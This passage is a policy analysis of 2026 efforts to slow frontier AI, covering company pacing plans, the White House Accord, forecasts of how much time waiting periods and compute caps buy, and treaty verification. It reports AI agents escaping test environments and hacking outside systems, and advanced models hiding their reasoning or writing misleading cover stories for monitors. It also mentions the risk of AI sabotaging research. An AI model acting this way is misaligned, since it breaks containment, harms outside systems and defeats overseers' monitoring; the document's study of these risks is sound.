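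These clauses slightly resemble the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but that restraint depends on firms agreeing on a safe pace and detecting breaches. The companies had no common pace and no reliable way to inspect each other. The clauses therefore allow a company to follow a careless rival but give the rival little reason to be careful.

### Amodei's three steps

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading developers escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. These incidents made executives much more willing to discuss slowing down. In September, Amodei published a plan he called "pacing the frontier". Under the plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

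The first step is to embed evaluators in each company, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents and broken promises. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators in Anthropic's version get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

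The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, so Amodei wants a narrow waiver from American antitrust law. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished such individual exemptions in 2004. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while the United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

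A company can take only the first step alone. That step doesn't slow anything down, but it makes later promises checkable. METR began this work at Anthropic in October and within weeks publicly criticised the company's August risk report, though Anthropic's redactions show how much control a company can keep over what outsiders learn.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said almost immediately that his company would give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". In July, 1,386 employees had asked for something more difficult by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

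### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

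1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

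The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The four layers include useful safeguards, especially the outside auditor, but they do not set a level of capability at which a company must stop. A company could follow all four, discover that its controls were failing, and continue training while it repaired them. Compliance therefore takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it does not necessarily slow development.

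Internal checks also do little if executives can ignore them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) mentions a New York Times report from the same day that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee in the fourth layer could help if its members are willing to overrule management. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

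### OpenAI's stopping point

Altman was moving towards pacing before the accord. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that he told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepts that more attention to safety will have drawbacks but thinks it worthwhile. He also insists in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that pacing does not mean stopping.

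On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a pause at the time, which supports their later account. OpenAI apparently paused in response to events, not because a model had crossed a limit the company had set in advance.

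OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a line in November. He wants the industry to agree on limits based on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower number means better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

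OpenAI measures how well its models predict its own unpublished computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. It reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The proposal makes Carlsmith's condition more specific by using a number for capability and a test for safety. No company would cross the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

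Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. He also compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because o1 gained its advantage in later training. Companies could therefore obey a limit on pretraining and shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path".

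Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's motives. A limit on one stage of training gives companies a reason to move capability work to another. A common set of secret test material, held by an outside evaluator, could make the losses comparable but wouldn't stop companies from shifting work between stages. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, so each company would also judge itself.

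### Finished but not released

Two days after Pachocki's proposal, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies said unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

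The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean anything from a small minority to most of the research staff. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies don't deny the central claim in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

If the report is right, the delay affected release but not capability. Carlsmith's frontier includes unreleased systems, so a company can leave its safety range without releasing anything. Anthropic's spokesperson made nearly the same point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that withholds its best model from the public but uses it for research gives up revenue without necessarily slowing the race, since the model can help build its successor.

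The report also raises a difficulty for Pachocki's milestone. Developers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. A limit that depends on good monitoring needs a test that such a model couldn't fool.

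### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

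Anthropic combined this with two other limits, which leave different kinds of work free to continue:

| Step | When it ends | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security | Later stages of training for models that have already finished pretraining |
| Waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier | After 14 days | Safety and security work with the new model, and capability research with older ones |
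| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's filters against misuse improve | Use inside the company |

Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Its staff and models had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

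Anthropic moved people to safety work while it held pretraining back, which matters because a delay helps only if someone uses the time. This is the closest any case since 2023 has come to voluntarily putting safety first, because the company stated a condition and made capability work wait for it.

The main weakness is that Anthropic decides whether it has met its own standard. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay was part of a normal cycle, in which the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would use its computers for later training anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would make deception risky, because someone inside the company would expose it. METR's evaluators might be able to settle the question if they can compare the original training schedule with how the company actually used its computers.

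It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurts a company's position. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's race model, where a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, a company with even odds that falls six weeks behind would still win about 47% of the time. The 2.5 is Gan's assumption, but the result suggests that a company can take a delay like this once or twice and stay in the race.

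Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic either. It had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors might react differently to a delay that made a company miss a whole product generation.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei is concerned about self-improvement that runs without human understanding or intervention. He doesn't object to companies using AI to write code and make their chips run faster, as they have for years. The wait gives people time to study each new model before it can help produce the next one. But it isn't a safety condition, because it ends on a fixed date and bad test results would not automatically extend it.

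Amodei thinks the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this with the 14-day wait that Anthropic will adopt alone. If six more generations of models separate today's systems from one that nobody can stop, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Both totals are upper limits because researchers can still make progress with older models during each wait. Forecasters have tried to model how much time the waits would actually gain.

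The gap between 14 days and 90 is a fair measure of how much competition affects a company that openly favours slowing down. Amodei is willing to accept the 90-day wait if his rivals must too.

The waiting period is one of five elements that he wants in a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block both release and internal training, a power that no voluntary scheme so far has given to outsiders. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, and they could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. He wants the law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they comply.

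### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei gives several reasons for Anthropic to build a technology that it thinks could be catastrophic. He says that a pause would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that if Anthropic builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially, it can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices.

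He describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% of the time if a rival does. On those figures, stopping alone would be a mistake, but the calculation also depends on Anthropic's chance of getting there first and the harm it does by making the race faster. If its chance is one in three, staying in the race adds less than seven percentage points to the 60%. Anthropic should then leave if its presence lowers the chance that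 things go well, whoever wins, by more than that. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect, and the company's leaders have an obvious interest in thinking it small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same complaint without the numbers. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead a race on safety, which encourages other companies to run both races. If even the best safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

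Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not anyone else does. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down somewhat when he should stop the car. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance of delaying it. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

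The second half of that name is important. If rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic's absence alone might delay superintelligence very little, as in Gan's model, where rivals slow down only partially. The case for stopping then depends on whether the shock would move governments or other companies to act. The fog comparison leaves this out because it has only one car.

So far, the companies have mostly copied safety measures that barely slow them down. OpenAI offered to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within about a day. The companies have also adopted similar escape clauses. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but by October 2024 it could consider doing so whenever another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own versions of this clause within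 the next six months.

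## Forecasting models: how much time each slowdown measure buys

A two-week wait doesn't necessarily delay advanced AI by two weeks, because the rest of a company's research continues during the wait and the effects of several waits can add up. Estimating the time gained requires a model of how AI research produces better AI. Most of the estimates published in late 2026 rely on the AI Futures Project's model. Gan also used the project's judgments to calculate the best time for a pause.

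### From computing power to dates

The model measures capability as effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In simplified form, this is the total, over all training so far, of

T × S,

where T is the computing power in use for training at each moment and S is the efficiency of the software at that moment. The model has simulated training in this way only since the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. A better algorithm now has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, which makes very fast progress less likely.

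S rises through research, in which people and AI systems write the code for experiments, computing power runs them, and "research taste" is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI supplies more coding labour and eventually better taste, so S rises faster and the next AI is better still. But good ideas become harder to find, and even a company with unlimited AI programmers has a limited number of chips for experiments. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), some simulations go from fully automated research to superintelligence within months, while in others the feedback fades until the company gets more computing power.

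The policy estimates use two milestones:

- Full automation of AI research arrives with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose research taste matches that of the best human. A company would rather have only such systems than only the world's best human researchers.
- Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives with a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

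An earlier milestone, full automation of coding, ties the model to current data. The simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. Extrapolating company revenue, or the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the uncertain numbers for all three methods.

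Forecasters estimate how long a policy would delay advanced AI by changing the model's inputs to represent the policy and comparing the new dates with the old ones. A pretraining delay reduces T for some weeks. A waiting period makes the company do its research with older AI systems. A cap on computing power leaves less for experiments, AI researchers and training. Running the comparison with many parameter values gives a distribution of delays, and the published figure is usually its median.

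### Days, weeks and months

On 1 December, the day after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of the delay and of two waiting periods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, had already estimated the effect of a cap. All four belong to the AI Futures Project's work:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
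|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Rapid self-improvement | About a year |

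The figures for the 60 to 90 day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. Lifland calls that assumption generous.

The pretraining delay gains so little time partly because experiments and the later stages of training can continue. Missed training also takes less time to make up as algorithms and computing power improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If computing power also grows 2.8-fold, as ronbodkin (2026) assumes in *AI Takeoff*, a company can do nearly ten times as much effective training per day at the end of a year as at the start. Six weeks of training missed at the start would then be about 3% of the total a year later, and the company could make it up in five days. If half of its training had continued, it would need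 two and a half days.

The same six-week stop just before a milestone would postpone it by about 33 days, because the company would have had little time to improve its methods and add chips. The timing of the stop therefore matters a great deal. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of Anthropic's delay. One possible reason is that companies train separate models, while the simplified formula treats all training as one continuous run.

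A waiting period works differently, because it repeatedly takes the best research assistant away. If research runs at speed v₁ with the previous model and v₂ with the new one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − v₁/v₂)

days for each new model. When the new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. When it makes research twice as fast, the wait costs 30. The losses add up from one model to the next and are largest when each new model speeds up research a lot, which helps explain why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

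Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model up to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he had hoped for from pacing. At the 60-day rate of about two days gained per day of waiting, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since the 60-day wait gains less per day than the 14-day one.

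### Capping research instead of delaying it

Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, including experiments, training, data generation and the AI agents that do the work. In their example, a company reduces this share from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that hardly advances capability rises from 4% to 11%. They give a rough estimate of a year's delay, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

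A simple formula gives some idea of why a cap might gain so much more than a wait. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Cutting research's share of computing power from 64% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of what it had. If labour stayed the same, algorithms would improve at about 52% of their former pace, so a year of progress would take nearly two. If AI agents did all the labour, the cut would reduce labour too, because the agents run on the same chips. The pace would then fall to 23%, and a year of progress would take more than four. A company that kept adding chips would lose less time.

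Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had set out a wider range of measures in August:

- A temporary pause would stop all improvement of frontier models, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares could reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, which would leave 5% for everything else.
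- A limit on research assistants could allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research.
- A risk ceiling, with outside assessors, might hold existential risk below 1% a month. Even that would add up to 11% over a year.

They preferred the risk ceiling in principle but thought it would be the hardest to implement well. They also advised choosing either minimum shares or the limit on research assistants. By November, two of them had come to prefer a combination, if politics allowed it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) rate a cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more of its effect later. They also consider a freeze, which would bar any model above a chosen capability level from AI research,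 however old it was.

### Other evidence on computing power

Whether a cap gains a year depends on how heavily AI research relies on computing power, and some evidence on this comes from outside the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* studies the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and concludes that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of task length. If task length now doubles every six months, this would delay a milestone five doublings away from two and a half years to five. Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fit the relationship between training compute and task length that the paper's theory predicts. But the theory leaves out an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone, the case where a slowdown might matter most.

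Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more sceptical that caps on computing power alone would slow innovation much. He estimated how much computing power developers needed to find 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap does little to stop discoveries that need only small experiments, but a company still needs a lot of computing power to train a large model with those discoveries. The AI Futures model now accounts for this. Barnett also found that the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations doubles each year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

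Tadepalli's evidence favours caps on computing power. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that faster researchers gave the company a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. When he counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. This split is partly an accounting choice, since the extra chips were worth buying largely because AI had made the researchers faster. But whichever way the gains are divided, a company that could not get the chips would have gained less from its AI.

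### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland presents the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions, and the model's recent record supports that caution. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's report then implied a speedup of at least that size. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance in August of fully automated AI research before 2029. After the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expected it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Rebuilding the model in 2025 had moved its median date for automated coding by three to five years, more than the new evidence had. The builders describe many of its parameters as "intuitive guesses", and Kokotajlo trusts its estimate of when the final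 acceleration begins more than its estimate of how fast that acceleration will be.

An error in the forecast dates doesn't always produce an equal error in the estimated delay. If an assumption puts AI's arrival two years too early both with and without a waiting period, the difference between the two dates may still be about right. But an error about how much each new model speeds up research affects the estimated delay directly.

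ronbodkin's variant shows how much one such assumption can matter. It separates the skill of making small experiments work on a large scale from the skill of judging whether good test scores reflect real improvement. The second is harder to practise, because feedback is scarce. If it improves at 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the white-collar milestone arrives in February 2029. If it improves at 3, as in the AI Futures model, the milestone arrives in June 2027. The difference is 20 months, much more than any waiting period in the table gains. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another doubt, that companies may not be able to coordinate huge numbers of AI researchers well enough to use them all at once. Either bottleneck would make new models less useful to research, so a waiting period would probably gain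 less, but there would also be more time without one.

If progress is fast, a slowdown measure may have too little time to work. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for November, the median date for fully automated research was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A measure that starts in January 2027 would have about a month to affect the milestone under the earliest of these forecasts and a year or more under the latest.

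The forecasters also have strong views about policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they wanted an international agreement on a verified slowdown, and Lifland now favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. These views might incline them to find small measures inadequate, and their largest estimate is for a measure they proposed. They acknowledge that they may have chosen parameters that confirm what they already believed. However, they support waiting periods despite the modest estimates, and they have put the model online so that others can change its assumptions. Gould and Bostock's result confirms that the model produces delays of this size, but it does not test the assumptions they share with Lifland.

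Every estimate also assumes that companies obey. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could do forbidden research on unmonitored computers during a waiting period as much as under a cap. Companies would also have to act together, since a competitor level with Anthropic that didn't wait might reach the milestone on its original date.

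### When a month is worth having

The time a measure gains is only part of its effect on safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap frees 45 percentage points of computing power from capability research, but only seven go to other research, which may not all be safety work, and most of the rest goes to customers. The cap therefore gains time but gives safety researchers little extra computing power, unless a company or regulator reserves a larger share for them.

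*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers the reverse case, in which extra safety research takes computing power from customers and leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In that model, doing much of the extra work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Under the same limit on losses to customers, the best rule that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on optimistic assumptions about what safety research can achieve, but they show that a measure can greatly improve safety without delaying new capabilities.

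In the earlier example with random arrival times, delaying capability by 126 days would raise the chance that safety comes first from 33% to only about 34%, or to 44% if AI had made both safety and capability research ten times as fast. Waiting periods have an advantage because much of the time they gain comes late, when AI could be doing a lot of the safety work. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen that period, or may even shorten it, and prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

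A waiting period can also have a benefit that delay estimates don't measure. Lifland and colleagues point out that restricting research to older models postpones when an AI doing that research could sabotage it or train the next model to serve the AI's own goals.

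## Policy design studies: agreeing on, verifying and ending a slowdown

Anyone who designs a slowdown has to get companies to obey it and keep outsiders from catching up. If it is to change the order in which safety and capability arrive, and not only the date, it has to meet four conditions:

- Its participants include everyone who could soon reach the frontier.
- They can check whether the others are complying.
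- Safety research continues in the meantime.
- There is a sound test for deciding when capability may advance again.

A slowdown that falls short on one of these can lose much of its benefit. In the earlier example with random arrival times, holding capability back for five years raised the chance that safety comes first from 33% to 48%. If developers outside the agreement carried on at 30% of the world's previous pace, the chance would rise only to 43%. If everyone joined but the agreement collapsed after two years, it would reach only 40%.

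### Halting and approving

A company can slow down alone, either by using up a lead or by accepting that it will fall behind. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its example doesn't lead others to pause. Irving doubts that it is any easier to get a company to promise to pause once its rivals do, since it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing. The company would need the same kind of evidence to decide that its example had failed, but it would already have paused by then.

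Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about governments restraining companies within their own borders, and even more pessimistic about restraint between countries. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and aircraft makers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise review each company's safety case, keep the company's secrets, and decide whether it may take the next step, but no such authority exists over rival countries.

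Carlsmith divides the work of any slowdown scheme into red-lighting (halting development) and green-lighting (approving a further step once it is safe enough). A pure halt is simpler, because nobody has to judge a safety argument. Carlsmith still thinks designers should plan for approvals, mainly because he doubts that a halt would last for decades, since leaders change, countries withdraw and secret projects catch up. Researchers would need to make AI safer before the halt ends, and he wants them to do so by studying actual AI systems and using those systems to help with the research. He pictures a series of decisions, one at each new level of capability, as in a responsible scaling policy, which would be much more useful than a single long pause followed by a return to the old race.

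How long a halt has to last also depends on who does the safety research. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want to use the time to make humans more intelligent, and to leave alignment to those more intelligent humans. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade by biological means, because researchers would have to develop the methods, create the people and wait for them to do the work. Whole brain emulation could be faster once it existed, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A halt of a few years therefore suits hardly any plan except one in which AI systems do much of the safety research.

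### Chips can be counted, ideas can't

Carlsmith thinks computing power is the most promising thing to control. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, special-purpose hardware in each data centre would record what the chips do, and a separate data centre that both sides trust would check the records without revealing the secrets in them. The report describes much poorer prospects for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political barriers are severe.

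Algorithmic research leaves far fewer traces. It takes skilled people and some chips for experiments, and a government could sponsor it in secret. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If a leading developer pauses and a secret project has a fraction s of its computing power, the project catches up after

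h × log₂(1/s),

where h is the halving time. This gives:

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Cutting the number of hidden chips tenfold only about doubles the wait, so finding nearly all of them gains less time than one might hope. Research during a pause could progress more slowly than assumed, because there would be fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI systems do the research.

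Countries could also try to ban algorithmic research. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most of it at home, as governments already do with chemical and biological weapons research. But it would find it very hard to confirm that a rival had stopped, and the surveillance needed to be sure would be frightening. If each country expects the other to continue in secret, both have a reason to do the same, and the race continues through algorithms alone. That might also make them trust the limits on chips less.

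Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, that nobody was building a world-ending system. He doubts that it could be confident for decades. He also thinks the first few years are the most valuable for safety research, which would usually be true if researchers solve the easiest problems first.

### The problem of shared secrets

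When the participants are rivals, approving new training is harder than halting it. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable system and has to convince an international body that this is safe. The safety case may contain America's most valuable algorithms. Some of the body's staff will be Chinese, or may secretly work for China, so American officials will assume the algorithms will leak. If China has a secret project, every approval strengthens that project and shortens the time the agreement can last.

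Carlsmith sees a few ways around this problem, all with drawbacks. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its algorithmic lead even if the agreement later failed. Countries could also abandon approvals and halt development. They might find reviewers whom both sides trust, or use AI systems that check a safety case and report only the verdict, though nobody has shown that this would work. Or one country could impose the rules on the others and approve its own systems, which would avoid the leak but give that country enormous power.

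### Three designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040*, which announces the plan, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction and says it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Approval by safety case is the approach closest to existing company policies.

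| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States and China, then as many countries as possible | United States and China, with others joining later | Companies under a common regulator or auditor |
| What it limits | Size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Capability, under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Any model without a convincing case |
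| How others check | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Audited data centres and published algorithms | Auditors review each company's argument |
| Safety research | With existing and small new models, for decades if necessary | With increasingly capable AI in guarded data centres | Mostly inside the companies |
| When capability advances | After a long record of success and broad agreement on methods | When both governments agree | When the auditors accept the case |

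### The treaty

The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars.

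Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips would take about four years to do 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to do 10²².

The treaty's most controversial part, the ban on some research, is there because better algorithms would let people train capable systems with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody with half a million dollars could then train a system with that capability in two weeks without being detected. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have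 to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself, and a different approach to AI might need far less.

Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they think the ban could be narrow because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Inspectors would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of those runs would be evidence of secret research. These measures partly address Carlsmith's worry, but a country could evade the training-run check by keeping its secret researchers away from permitted runs.

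If a country builds dangerous AI openly, the coalition would start with sanctions and export controls and could go as far as disrupting the project. The treaty has no end date. The conditions for lifting it might include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus on methods that work for superintelligence, and a single monitored project to build it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

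Carlsmith thinks standards like these can be too high. As in the timing models, waiting stops being worthwhile once another year reduces the risk from AI by less than the risk it adds from other causes, which he puts at about 0.1%. People who insist on proof or near-unanimity could keep waiting long after the gain had fallen below that. The reply is that nobody can measure a reduction that small, and ending the wait too early is the mistake that people couldn't correct.

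AI progress since 2025 has also weakened the treaty's design. The treaty controls training on the assumption that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that models can already do this or soon will. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models may be used for, because their owners could otherwise secretly use them to search for better algorithms.

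### Plan A

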